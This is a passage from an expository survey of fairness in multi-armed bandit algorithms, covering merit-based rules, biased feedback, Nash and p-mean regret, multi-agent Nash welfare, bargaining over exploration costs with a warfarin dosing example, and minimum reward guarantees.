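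Xue and colleagues prove that, in general, the best fair policy randomises only within a distance 1/L of the cut-off. The two treatments are nearly equally good for people there, so randomising reduces the benefit only slightly. The average loss per person is of order 1/L², since both the number of people affected and the amount each loses shrink as L grows. In the charity's case it is 1/(24L²), or 26 successes per 10,000 applicants when L is 4 and 104 when L is 2.

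Learning the best fair policy is harder than learning the best unrestricted one. For the unrestricted policy, the charity only needs to know which treatment is better for each person. The best fair policy also depends on how many people are on each side of the cut-off. If most applicants near the cut-off are just above it, the charity should set the chance of coaching there higher than one half, because that helps more people than it harms. With d features, the cut-off is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, and the best chance of coaching can vary along it.

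Xue and colleagues' algorithm first assigns treatments by coin toss, for a number of rounds that grows roughly with √T. It then recomputes its policy each time the number of rounds doubles. At each update, it sets every past applicant's probability to maximise estimated reward within the similarity limits, then extends those probabilities to all possible applicants. When features vary continuously, the algorithm needs no further deliberate exploration, because randomisation near the cut-off keeps producing results for both treatments.

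Its regret against the best fair policy is of order

√T for up to three features, and T^((d − 2)/(d − 1)) for four or more

apart from logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound, which they prove for one common way of measuring distance, shows that no algorithm that always obeys the rule can do better. The proof keeps the rewards fixed and changes only how people are distributed near the cut-off. With many features, the surface has room for many separate patches, and the system has to learn about each one. For 10,000 people, √T is 100, but the expression for four features is about 464 and for ten features about 3,600.

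The predicted T^(2/3) growth in regret is a worst case. In simulations with symmetric data, regret grew roughly as √T even with four features, because the best chance at the cut-off was one half everywhere. When Xue and colleagues built a case where that chance varied, regret grew at close to the predicted rate. They also tested the algorithm on real records, where the system earned a reward for each correct label. Relaxing L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on census data about income and from 54.0% to 57.5% on data about employment. These tests show a modest loss of accuracy under the stricter setting, but nobody received or lost anything because of the labels.

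The rule's main weakness is that someone has to define similarity. Joseph and colleagues point out that much of the difficulty lies in this choice, and they avoid it by comparing people only on expected reward. If the charity's score includes the applicant's postcode, two people with the same skills may count as very different. If the score leaves out a feature that affects success, the rule requires the charity to treat people alike whose needs differ.

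### When the measure of merit is biased

The strongest objection to all merit-based rules is that the data may be biased. The charity counts a success when someone finds a job, so if employers discriminate against the third group, its measured rate of 0.4 partly reflects their prejudice. A rule that follows merit then gives the group a smaller share of places because of that prejudice.

Merit-based rules work well against the part of the problem that comes from a shortage of data. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that follow the greedy rule when they hire. Even a slight imbalance in population size frequently leads these firms to hire few minority workers, so they tend to keep underestimating them. Komiyama and Noda propose a temporary hiring subsidy or the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to consider minority candidates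 at the interview stage. FairBandits would also prevent much of this harm, because it can't favour the majority until the evidence supports doing so.

More data doesn't help if the measurements are biased. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, imagine a lender that judges loans by the down payment, which is biased against one group, although the final repayment is not. Their algorithm estimates and corrects the bias for each group, and they measure regret against the true rewards. They assume that the groups' true average rewards are equal, so any difference between the measured averages counts as bias. If the charity made the same assumption, its three groups would have equal merit and each would get a third of the places. Those equal shares would follow entirely from the assumption, which someone who believes that the groups really differ has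 no reason to accept.

*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) does not rely on that assumption. In its model, an option's true value depends only on its features, and prejudice adds a fixed amount to the evaluations of one group and subtracts it from the other's. This distorts comparisons between groups but not rankings within them. An algorithm that doesn't correct for the bias can keep choosing a favoured but inferior option for ever, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

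To estimate the bias, the system may have to try options that it already knows are poor, because they allow a clean comparison between the groups. This raises the worst-case regret from order √T to order T^(2/3). The extra difficulty disappears when one group contains all the near-best options, since the system can then identify that group with little regret. The method corrects prejudiced evaluation, such as an examiner marking down a minority candidate, but not disadvantage already in the features. If the candidate had worse schooling and the system uses schooling as a feature, it treats the result as lower merit.

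People can also distort the measurements deliberately, for example by buying clicks. Zhang and Wang show that a small amount of manipulation, growing only as a power of log T, can make their fair algorithm for smoothly varying rewards favour one of two equally good arms in a constant fraction of rounds. Regret stays at the same order because the arms are equally good, so a platform that monitors only its reward may never notice. Their more robust versions explore for longer and require stronger evidence before favouring any arm. For linear rewards, this adds regret proportional to the total manipulation, and the platform must know an upper limit on that total in advance.

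None of these corrections applies when the measurement is accurate and the disadvantage is real. If the third group succeeds less often because its members live far from most employers, 0.4 is its true success rate. A defender of merit can still ask whether the charity is rewarding the right thing. In the earlier example where many of the first group would have found work anyway, coaching raised a person's chances by 0.1 in that group and by 0.4 in the second. The first group gets 1.4 times as many places as the second if merit means the final success rate, but the second gets four times as many as the first if merit means the difference coaching makes.

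## The case for protecting those who are served first

Minimum shares and merit-based shares mostly protect the people who are the arms. But when the charity's arms are the three coaching methods, with success rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the people at risk are the clients who arrive first. Ordinary regret adds up everyone's losses and compares the total with a long horizon, so the early clients' losses look small. Those who think early arrivals deserve protection object that these losses fall on particular people, who get nothing in return.

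Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* that the average benefit in a clinical trial can be high even if doctors test drugs carelessly on the first patients. The other standard measure, simple regret, counts only the expected loss in the last round, so it ignores those patients. Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, give the example of a government that installs solar panels in one household after another while it learns which type works best. The first households may get inferior panels so that later ones get good ones.

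### Nash regret and p-mean regret

Barman and colleagues replace the ordinary mean of people's benefits with Nash welfare. Let m₁ be the first client's expected benefit, m₂ the second's, and so on up to the horizon T. These are *ex ante* figures, averaged over everything that chance might do from the start of the programme. Nash regret is

best arm's mean reward − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T)

This is a loss per client, not a total. Krishna and colleagues generalise it to p-mean regret:

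best arm's mean reward − ((m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_T^p) / T)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives ordinary regret per client, and letting p approach 0 gives Nash regret. Lower values put more weight on the people who do worst. Suppose ten of 100 patients have an expected benefit of 0.4, the other ninety have 0.7, and the best treatment's mean is 0.7:

| p | Type of average | Welfare | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
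| 1 | Ordinary mean | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| 0 | Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 0.662 | 0.038 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.651 | 0.049 |
| −5 | | 0.581 | 0.119 |
| −20 | | 0.449 | 0.251 |
| towards −∞ | Worst-off person's benefit | 0.400 | 0.300 |

The first three results are close because an expected benefit of 0.4 isn't extremely low. If the ten patients' expected benefit were 0.01 instead, the ordinary mean would be 0.631, the geometric mean 0.458 and the harmonic mean 0.089.

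For every p below 1, a small transfer of benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises welfare. When the better-off person loses much more than the worse-off person gains, the result can depend on p. If one patient's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.5 so that another's can rise from 0.4 to 0.5, Nash welfare and the harmonic mean both fall, but welfare at p = −2 rises. Someone therefore has to choose p, just as they would have to choose the size of a floor or the steepness of a merit function. Barman and colleagues argue that Nash welfare follows from general principles and so isn't an ad hoc choice. For example, it doesn't matter which person gets which benefit, and changing the units of measurement doesn't alter the ranking of policies.

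### Why plain UCB can score badly

In the longer 2022 version of their paper, Barman and colleagues show that UCB can have almost the worst possible Nash regret. In their example, one treatment always works and another practically never does. With 10,000 patients, UCB gives the useless treatment to about 18 of them before its uncertainty bonus becomes too small to matter. Ordinary regret is only about 0.002 per patient. But the results are so predictable that the same 18 arrivals get the useless treatment in almost every run, so their expected benefit is nearly zero. Because Nash welfare multiplies everyone's benefits together, those near-zero values reduce it to at most 1/10,000 for the whole population. Nash regret is then at least 0.9999 out of a possible 1.

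This example needs an unrealistically bad treatment, with a success rate below one in e^10,000. If the treatment worked once in a thousand cases, Nash regret would be only about 0.01.

The remedy by Barman and colleagues, the Nash confidence bound algorithm, has two phases:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, draw an arm at random with equal chances.
2. After that, choose the arm with the highest value of its success rate so far plus 4√(success rate × ln T / n), where n is the number of results from that arm.

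In the first phase, each client has a one-in-k chance of getting the best of the k arms, so nobody's expected benefit is below 1/k of the best arm's mean. In the second phase, an arm's bonus shrinks as its success rate falls and as its results accumulate. An arm that has never succeeded gets no bonus, so the system doesn't go back to it.

Barman and colleagues prove that a refined version, which ends the random phase once one arm has accumulated enough reward, has Nash regret of order

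√(k ln T / T)

No algorithm can do better than order √(k/T), because that limit applies to ordinary regret and the geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. In the long run, protecting early arrivals in this sense therefore adds almost nothing to regret.

In shorter programmes, the random phase can take up most of the rounds. With two treatments and 10,000 patients, the first version of the algorithm would choose at random for about 8,250 of them. Roughly 4,100 patients would get the useless treatment, compared with 18 under plain UCB, yet Nash regret would be much lower because everyone in the random phase would have an even chance of the better treatment. In the coaching example, the algorithm would choose at random for about 8,000 of 10,000 clients, and its Nash regret would be about 0.14. Plain UCB's would be at most about 0.013, judging by the number of rounds that Khamaru and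 Zhang's formula predicts for each method. The random phase is a small fraction of the rounds only when the horizon is very long. With a hundred million patients, for example, it is just over 1%. The constants come from a proof, so a practical version could explore much less, but it would lose the guarantee.

Later papers simplified the algorithm. Krishna and colleagues follow random exploration with ordinary UCB1, but they assume that every arm's mean is above a certain threshold, which excludes the case where UCB fails. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2025) drops that assumption by exploring until at least one arm has been tried enough times and its average reward is clearly above zero. It shuffles the arms for each block of k clients, so every client in the block has the same chance of each arm. The algorithm therefore relies mainly on random exploration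 and doesn't need the modified bonus. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) and *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) extend Nash regret to arms whose rewards depend on their features, so that results from one arm give information about others.

### The price of stricter fairness

Random exploration becomes expensive when p is negative. Researchers write q = −p, so a larger q means stricter protection of the worst-off. Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury proved that their algorithm's regret is of order k^((q+1)/2)/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, but nobody knew how much of the dependence on k was unavoidable. In July 2026, Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, settled the question. For any algorithm and any fixed q, there are arms for which its regret is at least of order

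σ × √(k^max(1, q) / T)

where σ measures how noisy the results are. When q is at most 1, this is the same limit as for ordinary regret. Above 1, regret contains a factor of k^(q/2), and the number of clients needed to bring it down to a given level grows in proportion to k^q. Doubling the number of arms doubles that number when q is 1, but multiplies it by eight when q is 3.

The proof uses a needle-in-a-haystack case. One arm has a mean reward of μ, all the others have a mean of zero, and the system doesn't know which arm is the good one. A client's expected benefit is μ times the chance that the system picks the good arm, which is 1/k at the start if there are k arms. With ten arms, the first clients can expect only a tenth of what later ones get. If 1% of clients are in this position and the rest expect the full μ, the ordinary mean is 0.9% below μ. Welfare is 8% below μ at q = 1, 29%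 below at q = 2 and 55% below at q = 3.

The system can't escape this position quickly because it learns very little at first. Useless arms produce the same noise wherever the good arm is, so the proof can attribute all new information to the rounds in which the system picks the good arm. The information gained from one client is at most μ²/2σ² times the chance of picking that arm, and this chance starts low and rises only as the system gains information. So on the order of σ²/μ² clients have an expected benefit close to μ/k, and each adds about k^q to the sum that determines welfare. If their total contribution, k^q × σ²/μ², is comparable to the horizon T, the loss is a fixed fraction of μ. The hardest case for a given horizon is therefore μ = σ√(k^q/T), which gives the lower bound.

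Uniform exploration does worse than this because it collects enough results from every arm before it starts to favour any of them. It keeps about k times as many clients at the lowest level of expected benefit, which increases the regret by a factor of √k.

The lower bound describes a worst case. In the coaching example, a client whose method is drawn at random has an expected benefit of 0.533, because even the worst method works 40% of the time. The loss would be closer to the bound for a hospital screening many drugs, most of which did nothing.

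### Pairing each risky choice with a safe one

Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury also give an algorithm, UCB-HARE, that matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. The letters HARE stand for "harmonic anchored rank exploration". It works like this:

1. Shuffle the arms into a random order.
2. Serve clients in pairs. Toss a coin to decide which of the two gets an exploratory choice and which gets a safe one.
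3. For the exploratory choice, follow a fixed schedule that tries the second arm in the order half as often as the first, the third arm a third as often, and so on.
4. For the safe choice, subtract a margin of error from each arm's average result. If any arm is still above zero, use the one with the highest value, called the anchor. If none is, repeat the exploratory arm.
5. Once there is an anchor and every arm has enough results, switch to ordinary UCB.

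With five arms, the schedule begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 5. It lists the divisors of 1, then of 2, then of 3 and so on, leaving out any divisor larger than five.

The schedule gives the first few arms enough results early on. The good arm is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so it is among the first r arms with probability r/k. Once those arms have enough results, the system has found a good anchor with about that probability, and each client has an even chance of getting the safe choice. The lower limit on each client's expected benefit therefore rises in steps with r, from about 1/k of the best mean towards a fixed fraction of it. Under uniform exploration, the limit stays at 1/k of the best mean until the whole exploration phase ends.

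At each step, the penalty per client is proportional to (k/r)^q. With ten arms and q = 2, the penalties over the ten steps add up to about 155, compared with 1,000 if every step had the same penalty as the first. The uneven schedule makes the steps about three times as long, which reduces the saving with ten arms, but the saving grows with the number of arms.

The coin toss matters because the measure is *ex ante*. If the system always explored with the first client in each pair, half the clients would be certain to get the risky choice, and their low expected benefit would dominate the result. The anchor doesn't have to be the best arm. A drug known to do some good can protect patients while the system looks for a better one.

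In simulations with 50 arms and a million rounds, UCB-HARE's regret fell faster than that of the two earlier algorithms at p = −0.5, −2 and −20. Another simulation had 195 arms with a mean of 10 and five with means from 200 to 1,000. Under uniform exploration, the expected benefit stayed at about 25 throughout the first phase, while UCB-HARE raised it in steps as it found better anchors. In the 50-arm test, a safe arm was easy to find because the noise was small compared with most differences between the arms, which is rarely the case in medical data.

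At q = 10 and above, both kinds of algorithm stop improving for long periods, because the measure then depends almost entirely on the worst-off client. As q grows without limit, it depends only on that client, and learning has no value. If the charity knows nothing about the methods, the first client of the coaching programme can expect at most 0.533, so the worst-off client's regret is at least 0.167 however long the programme runs. A charity that always chose methods at random would do as well on this measure as one that learned to give everybody the best method.

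### Expected benefit and actual treatment

The chief weakness of Nash regret is that it counts what each patient could expect at the start, not what each one gets. Consider three ways to treat 100 patients, with treatments that work 40% and 70% of the time:

| How the system treats patients | Ordinary mean | Nash welfare of expected benefits | Average Nash welfare per run | Nash welfare in the worst run |
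|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first ten always get the worse treatment | 0.670 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| Ten patients chosen by lot get the worse treatment | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| In one run out of ten, everybody gets the worse treatment | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.400 |

Barman and colleagues use the second column of figures. On that measure, a lottery removes all the unfairness, although ten people still get the worse treatment. The third policy scores just as well on it, even though it sometimes fails everybody.

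Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a clinical trial happens only once, so an average over imaginary repetitions doesn't describe what happened to its patients. Ghosh proposes two stricter measures. One calculates Nash welfare for each possible run and averages the results, as in the third column. The other requires a limit on regret that holds in the actual run with high probability. The table shows why the second is needed, since the third policy looks best when results are averaged over runs, and only a guarantee for the single run rules it out. This danger is realistic, because the simulations by Robertson and colleagues included many short trials in which Thompson sampling favoured the worse treatment.

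Ghosh's algorithm serves the arms in rotation until one has accumulated enough reward, then uses a Nash confidence bound. Its regret on both stricter measures is still of order √(k/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. But this is again a long-run result. With 10,000 clients, the rotation would never end, because it stops only after one method has had about 34,800 successes.

The stricter measures also work only if every arm has a mean above zero. A single patient on a useless treatment makes the product for that run zero, whatever happens later. Barman and colleagues rejected run-by-run measures because an algorithm has to try an arm to find out that it is useless. Ghosh proves that the problem is unavoidable and assumes a positive minimum mean, which the algorithm doesn't need to know.

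Even these measures use the success rate of the treatment a patient gets, not whether the patient recovers. If they counted recoveries, one patient failing to recover would make Nash welfare zero, even if every patient got the best treatment.

Defenders of the *ex ante* measure can reply that somebody has to be among the first to try an unproven treatment, and that a lottery is a fair way to decide who. A patient deciding whether to join a trial also knows only the chances. This is a good defence of the second policy in the table, where patients share a risk that the system can't avoid, but not of the third. Under that policy, good prospects before the trial began are little comfort to most patients, because the system has already settled on their treatment by the time they arrive.

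### Harmful treatments and people who are arms

Nash welfare and the other p-means for p below 1 don't work sensibly with negative benefits, so this research assumes that no arm does harm on average. Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury argue that this is reasonable because doctors normally screen treatments for safety before comparing them. They add that the assumption allows a treatment to harm some individuals if its average effect isn't negative.

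Screening doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone has to take the drug before anyone knows it is safe. Those people are served before anyone in the trial, but the measure leaves them out, just as simple regret leaves out the first patients.

Nash regret also depends on the baseline from which benefit is measured. Suppose 35% of the charity's clients would find work without coaching. Methods with success rates of 0.7 and 0.4 then add 0.35 and 0.05 to a client's chances. If ten of 100 clients get the weaker method, measuring benefit by these added chances leaves ordinary regret at 0.030 but raises Nash regret from 0.038 to 0.062. If the weaker method added nothing, Nash welfare would be zero. It would also be zero in a trial that gave some patients an inactive placebo and measured benefit relative to no treatment.

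Finally, these measures do nothing for people who are arms. If the charity's arms are its three groups of applicants, the measures count only the person who gets the place in each round. Giving every place to the first group produces an expected benefit of 0.7 in every round, and therefore no regret at any value of p, although the other two groups get nothing. Barman and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues say that they study fairness across time, not fairness between arms. That is a reasonable choice, but protecting early arrivals can't replace a minimum share where people are competing to be chosen.

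The model also has one mean reward per arm for everyone. If a coaching method suits most clients but fails a minority, the system can give it to everyone and have no Nash regret, because Nash regret is calculated from the average benefit even for the clients the method fails.

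## The case for fairness between groups with different interests

Nash regret protects the clients who come first, but it assumes that one coaching method is best for everybody. Another view of fairness begins with multi-agent bandits, where each choice affects everyone, and people want different things from it. For example, the charity might pick one weekly session time for all its clients. Suppose it has 100 clients, of whom 60 can attend only in the evening and 40 only in the morning, and a session helps everyone who can attend.

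Hossain, Micha and Shah proposed this model in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*. After each choice, the system observes a separate random reward for each affected person, called an agent. Their examples include a company whose decisions affect all its employees and a conference whose reviewing rules affect several research communities.

If the charity adds up everyone's benefit, evenings beat mornings by 60 to 40, and an ordinary bandit algorithm will settle on evenings permanently. Hossain and colleagues call this the tyranny of the majority. Settling on mornings would be worse, so no single arm is fair. They therefore let the system give each arm a probability and draw an arm at random every round. Over many weeks, each session time's share of the weeks roughly matches its probability.

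To choose the probabilities, they maximise Nash welfare. Here it multiplies the expected rewards of different agents, whereas Nash regret multiplies those of clients who arrive at different times. If p is the chance of an evening session, Nash welfare is

p^60 × (1 − p)^40

which is largest when 60/p = 40/(1 − p), so p is 0.6.

| Aim | Evening sessions | Morning sessions | Clients helped in an average week |
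|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Largest Nash welfare | 60% | 40% | 52 |

The Nash solution balances percentage gains against percentage losses, added up across people. From an even split, moving one week in 100 from mornings to evenings raises the chances of 60 people by 2% and lowers the chances of 40 people by 2%, so the move is worthwhile. At 60/40, the same move would raise 60 people's chances by 1.67% and lower 40 people's by 2.5%, so the total gain equals the total loss.

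Hossain and colleagues also point out that the Nash solution always lies in the core, an idea from economics. A policy is in the core if no set of agents could take its proportional share of the probability and use it to make some of its members better off and none worse off. The evening clients are 60% of the total, so their own share would get them a session in 60% of weeks, and they could object to any policy that gave them less, such as an even split. The morning clients could likewise object to getting less than 40%, so only the 60/40 split is in the core.

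The Nash solution does not depend on how much each side gains. Suppose evening sessions help 90% of the people who can attend and morning sessions only 30%. The Nash solution still holds evening sessions in 60% of weeks, while the worst-off rule holds them in only 25%, so that everyone has a 22.5% chance of being helped. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* cites this indifference to scale as an advantage of Nash welfare, which also penalises inequality more gently than the worst-off rule does. A utilitarian would object that the Nash solution helps about 37 people a week, when evening sessions alone would help 54.

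The result depends on how the designer divides people up, as it does with shares in proportion to merit. If the charity treats its two groups as two agents, the result is an even split. Treating each individual as an agent avoids this problem but makes the learning harder.

### Learning the best mixture

Hossain and colleagues adapt three standard algorithms. The simplest, Explore-First, tries every arm a fixed number of times, finds the probabilities with the highest estimated Nash welfare, and uses them from then on. Its regret, measured in lost Nash welfare, grows as T^(2/3) over a horizon of T rounds. A version that spreads its exploration over time has the same rate and doesn't need to know the horizon. Their UCB version reaches √T, the best possible rate, by adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimated Nash welfare of each set of probabilities. But the bonus makes the search for the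 best probabilities much harder, and they know of no efficient way to carry it out.

In *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) fixed this by adding the bonus to each agent's estimated reward from each arm. Maximising Nash welfare is then a standard problem that a computer can solve quickly. With N agents, K arms and T rounds, their regret is of order √(NKT) + NK, ignoring logarithmic factors.

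These bounds use the plain product of the agents' rewards, which is tiny when there are many agents. In the timetable example the best possible product is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. A charity that held evening sessions every week for 10,000 weeks would have a product of zero throughout, but a total regret of only about 6 × 10⁻²⁶. That policy therefore satisfies a bound of order √(NKT), about 1,400 here, just as a fair one would. The proof by Jones and colleagues uses the small size of the product to treat any round in which many agents expect clearly less than the maximum as adding almost no regret. With many agents, the guarantee means little unless nearly all of them can do very well at once, in which case their interests hardly conflict.

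Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, use the geometric mean instead. It is 0.51 for the 60/40 policy and zero for evenings only, so the measure now reflects unfairness to the minority. However, learning is slower. They prove that with N agents and T rounds, regret must grow as T^((N − 1)/N) in the worst case, and they give an algorithm that achieves this rate. The rate is √T for two agents and T^0.9 for ten, or about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. For 100 agents it is close to T.

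The difficulty comes from agents who get almost nothing. With ten agents, raising one agent's expected reward from zero to 0.0001 raises its factor in the geometric mean from zero to about 0.4. A system therefore has to estimate very small rewards accurately, which takes a lot of data. This worst case is less relevant to the timetable, where any sensible policy gives everybody a substantial chance.

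If the system learns after each round what every arm would have given every agent, Zhang and colleagues achieve √T regret for any number of agents, even when rewards change arbitrarily over time. If it sees only the results of the arm it chose and rewards can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to T. The charity may be able to get the extra information easily, because it can ask its clients which sessions they could have attended.

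Other papers vary the set-up. In the work on taxi drivers, each driver goes to a different zone, and the system can probe some zones before assigning drivers. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) extends Nash welfare to rewards with several dimensions, which agents weigh differently.

### Who bears the cost of exploring

Groups can also conflict over who receives worse arms while the system learns, even when it can give each group its own best arm. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies a "grouped" bandit, in which each arrival belongs to a known group and each group can use only some of the arms. In the paper's simplest example, group A can use treatments 1 and 2, and group B can use treatments 1 and 3. Treatment 1 is the worst of the three, but the system has to try it on someone to find that out.

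In a simulation of this, the three treatments had mean results of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. Telling 0 from 0.5 takes more data than telling 0 from 0.7, so group A needs about twice as many trials of treatment 1 as group B does. If the groups share their data, group A's trials are more than enough for both. Each trial also lowers the expected result for a member of group A by only 0.5, compared with 0.7 for a member of group B. The total loss is therefore smallest when group A does all the exploring.

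Here are the expected losses over 10,000 rounds, using the same long-run formula that gives the minimum in Lai and Robbins:

| Arrangement | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 36.8 | 26.3 | 63.2 |
| Shared data, smallest total loss | 36.8 | 0 | 36.8 |
| Shared data, Nash bargaining | 27.4 | 13.2 | 40.6 |

Sharing data removes all of group B's loss and none of group A's, although group A produced the data. An ordinary UCB algorithm has this effect even if nobody intends it. The index of treatment 1 rises slowly and reaches 0.5, the value of group A's alternative, before it reaches 0.7, the level at which group B would try the treatment. A member of group A then tries it and the index falls again, so it almost never gets high enough for group B. In the simulation, group B's losses stopped growing after about 200 rounds.

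Baek and Farias prove that something similar happens in general. Under any policy with the smallest possible long-run regret, sharing data brings no benefit to the group whose best available arm is worse than every other group's. The people with the poorest options therefore bear the largest share of the burden of learning. The conflict disappears if the shared arm is the best one for group A, because its members then use it anyway and group B can learn from their results without making them worse off.

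The theorem's benchmark for each group is how it would do alone. By that benchmark, group A is no worse off in the long run, but it could be in the short run. Baek and Farias discuss an earlier example in which a minority does worse when a UCB algorithm also serves the majority. The majority's data lower the index of one arm, which steers the minority towards another arm that may be inferior. Baek and Farias show that this harm becomes negligible over a long enough horizon, but a patient in a short trial might still be worse off.

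### Bargaining over the gains

To divide the gains from sharing data, Baek and Farias use John Nash's theory of bargaining. A group's gain is the loss it would have had alone minus the loss it has when the groups share data. Nash proved that only one way of dividing gains satisfies four conditions:

- No other division makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- If the groups' positions are identical, they gain equally.
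- Changing the units or the zero point of a group's benefits doesn't affect the result.
- Removing options that the groups would not have chosen doesn't affect the result either.

That division maximises the product of the groups' gains. It rules out the arrangement with the smallest total loss, because group A gains nothing under that arrangement and the product is zero. In the example, group B does about a quarter of the trials of treatment 1, and the total loss is about a tenth above the minimum.

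Their algorithm, PF-UCB, re-estimates how best to divide the exploring among the groups before each round. When somebody arrives, it looks at the arms with the highest upper confidence bound for at least one group. If the person's group can use one of those arms and has done less than its share of the trials, the person gets that arm. Otherwise the person gets the available arm with the best results so far. In the long run, PF-UCB achieves the largest possible product of gains. In the simulation, it raised the total loss by 4.7% after 3,000 rounds.

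Baek and Farias also bound the price of fairness, which they define as the fraction of the total gain from sharing that the fair policy gives up. With G groups that could each gain equally, the fair policy keeps at least (2√G − 1)/G of the total, so the price is at most 25% for four groups and 64% for 25. The guarantee is weaker if some groups could gain much more than others. In problems with randomly generated access to arms, the typical price was far lower, at 7% for three groups and 1.5% for 50. In problems they built to make the conflict severe, it was 33% for three groups and 52% for 50.

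They applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Their data came from 5,700 patients in nine countries. They divided doses into low, medium and high, and fitted a model that predicts the right one from features such as age, weight and two genes. Then they calculated how much each racial group would lose in the long run while a system learned to dose patients. The table gives the expected number of extra wrong doses for each unit of ln T:

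| Racial group | Learning alone | Shared data, smallest total loss | Shared data, Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the smallest total loss, group C bears 90% of the loss and gains very little from sharing. Bargaining roughly triples its gain, from 7.6 to 24.6, and increases the total number of wrong doses by only about 1%. Group B bears most of the resulting loss. When Baek and Farias divided the patients by age instead, bargaining raised the younger group's gain from 13.1 to 15.4 and reduced the total gain by about 6%.

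This is good evidence that an efficient policy can place nearly all the burden of learning on one group, and that sharing the burden more fairly can add little to the total. But no patient received a dose chosen by the system, and the calculation assumes that the fitted model is exactly right. Also, if group B has access to a better treatment than group A, Baek and Farias's method shares the burden of finding this out but does not reduce the inequality.

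### A minimum fraction of each agent's best reward

Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, object that nobody can specify in advance what Nash welfare will guarantee. If the charity has promised the morning clients sessions in 45% of weeks, the Nash solution falls short, giving them 40%. They propose a floor on rewards instead. The designer promises each agent a fraction of the best expected reward that agent could get if the system considered nobody else, then maximises the total reward subject to these promises.

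With a guarantee of 30% for everybody, the charity would hold evening sessions 70% of the time and help 54 people in an average week, two more than under Nash welfare. Guarantees above 50% would be impossible, because the two groups want different arms. Manupriya and colleagues prove that guarantees can always be met if they add up to at most 100% across all agents, or if none exceeds one divided by the smaller of the number of agents and the number of arms. With two arms, for example, choosing at random gives everybody at least half of their best reward.

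Each guarantee is relative to what the agent could have got, so it does little for someone for whom no option works well. A client whose chance of success is at most 10% at any session time is guaranteed 3%.

Their algorithm, RewardFairUCB, starts by trying each arm about √T times. It then chooses the probabilities of using each arm to maximise an optimistic estimate of the total reward. It checks its promises by comparing an optimistic estimate of what each agent will get with a pessimistic estimate of that agent's best possible reward. This check is lenient, so the best fair policy almost certainly passes and the system doesn't lose reward by ruling it out, but the system may fall short of its promises while it learns. The total reward lost grows as √T and the total shortfall as T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than √T on either in the worst case.

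Manupriya and colleagues tested RewardFairUCB on film ratings by 6,039 users. The arms were 18 genres, and each user was guaranteed one eighteenth of the reward from their favourite genre. RewardFairUCB lost less total reward than two simpler methods but fell further short of the guarantees. The test was not demanding, because choosing genres at random would have met every guarantee. Random choice would also have met the 30% guarantee in their simulation with four agents and three arms.

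Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead guarantee the arms a minimum reward, such as a film supplier's minimum revenue across all categories. Suppose meeting that minimum takes half of the showings in a category. To work out this share, the platform needs to know how much the supplier's films earn there, and after T rounds it knows this only to within about 1/√T. If it shows the films too often it loses revenue, and if it shows them too rarely it breaks the guarantee. Over T rounds these errors add up to about √T, and they prove that in some cases no algorithm can avoid this. Their optimistic algorithm keeps the lost revenue to about log² T but lets the shortfall on the guarantees grow to about √T. Their pessimistic algorithm does the reverse.

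They also found that promised minimums help less with learning when there are several categories. With one category, the minimums provide the exploration, as floors on rounds do. With at least two categories and three suppliers, the best plan always leaves some supplier out of some category, so the platform must deliberately try that supplier's films there to learn about them. In such cases, the platform cannot avoid at least a logarithmic loss of revenue.

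Ben Yahmed and colleagues count a shortfall in any round, even if the platform makes up for it later. This matters to a small supplier who may not survive a month without income, even if the platform would overpay it the next month to reach the promised total.

### Equal influence over the choice

All these rules evaluate a policy by what people get from it. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* instead evaluates it by how much influence each person has on the choice. It draws on psychological research that found people value a fair process for its own sake. In one example, a court dismissed a woman's traffic ticket, but she left angry because the judge had never listened to her evidence.

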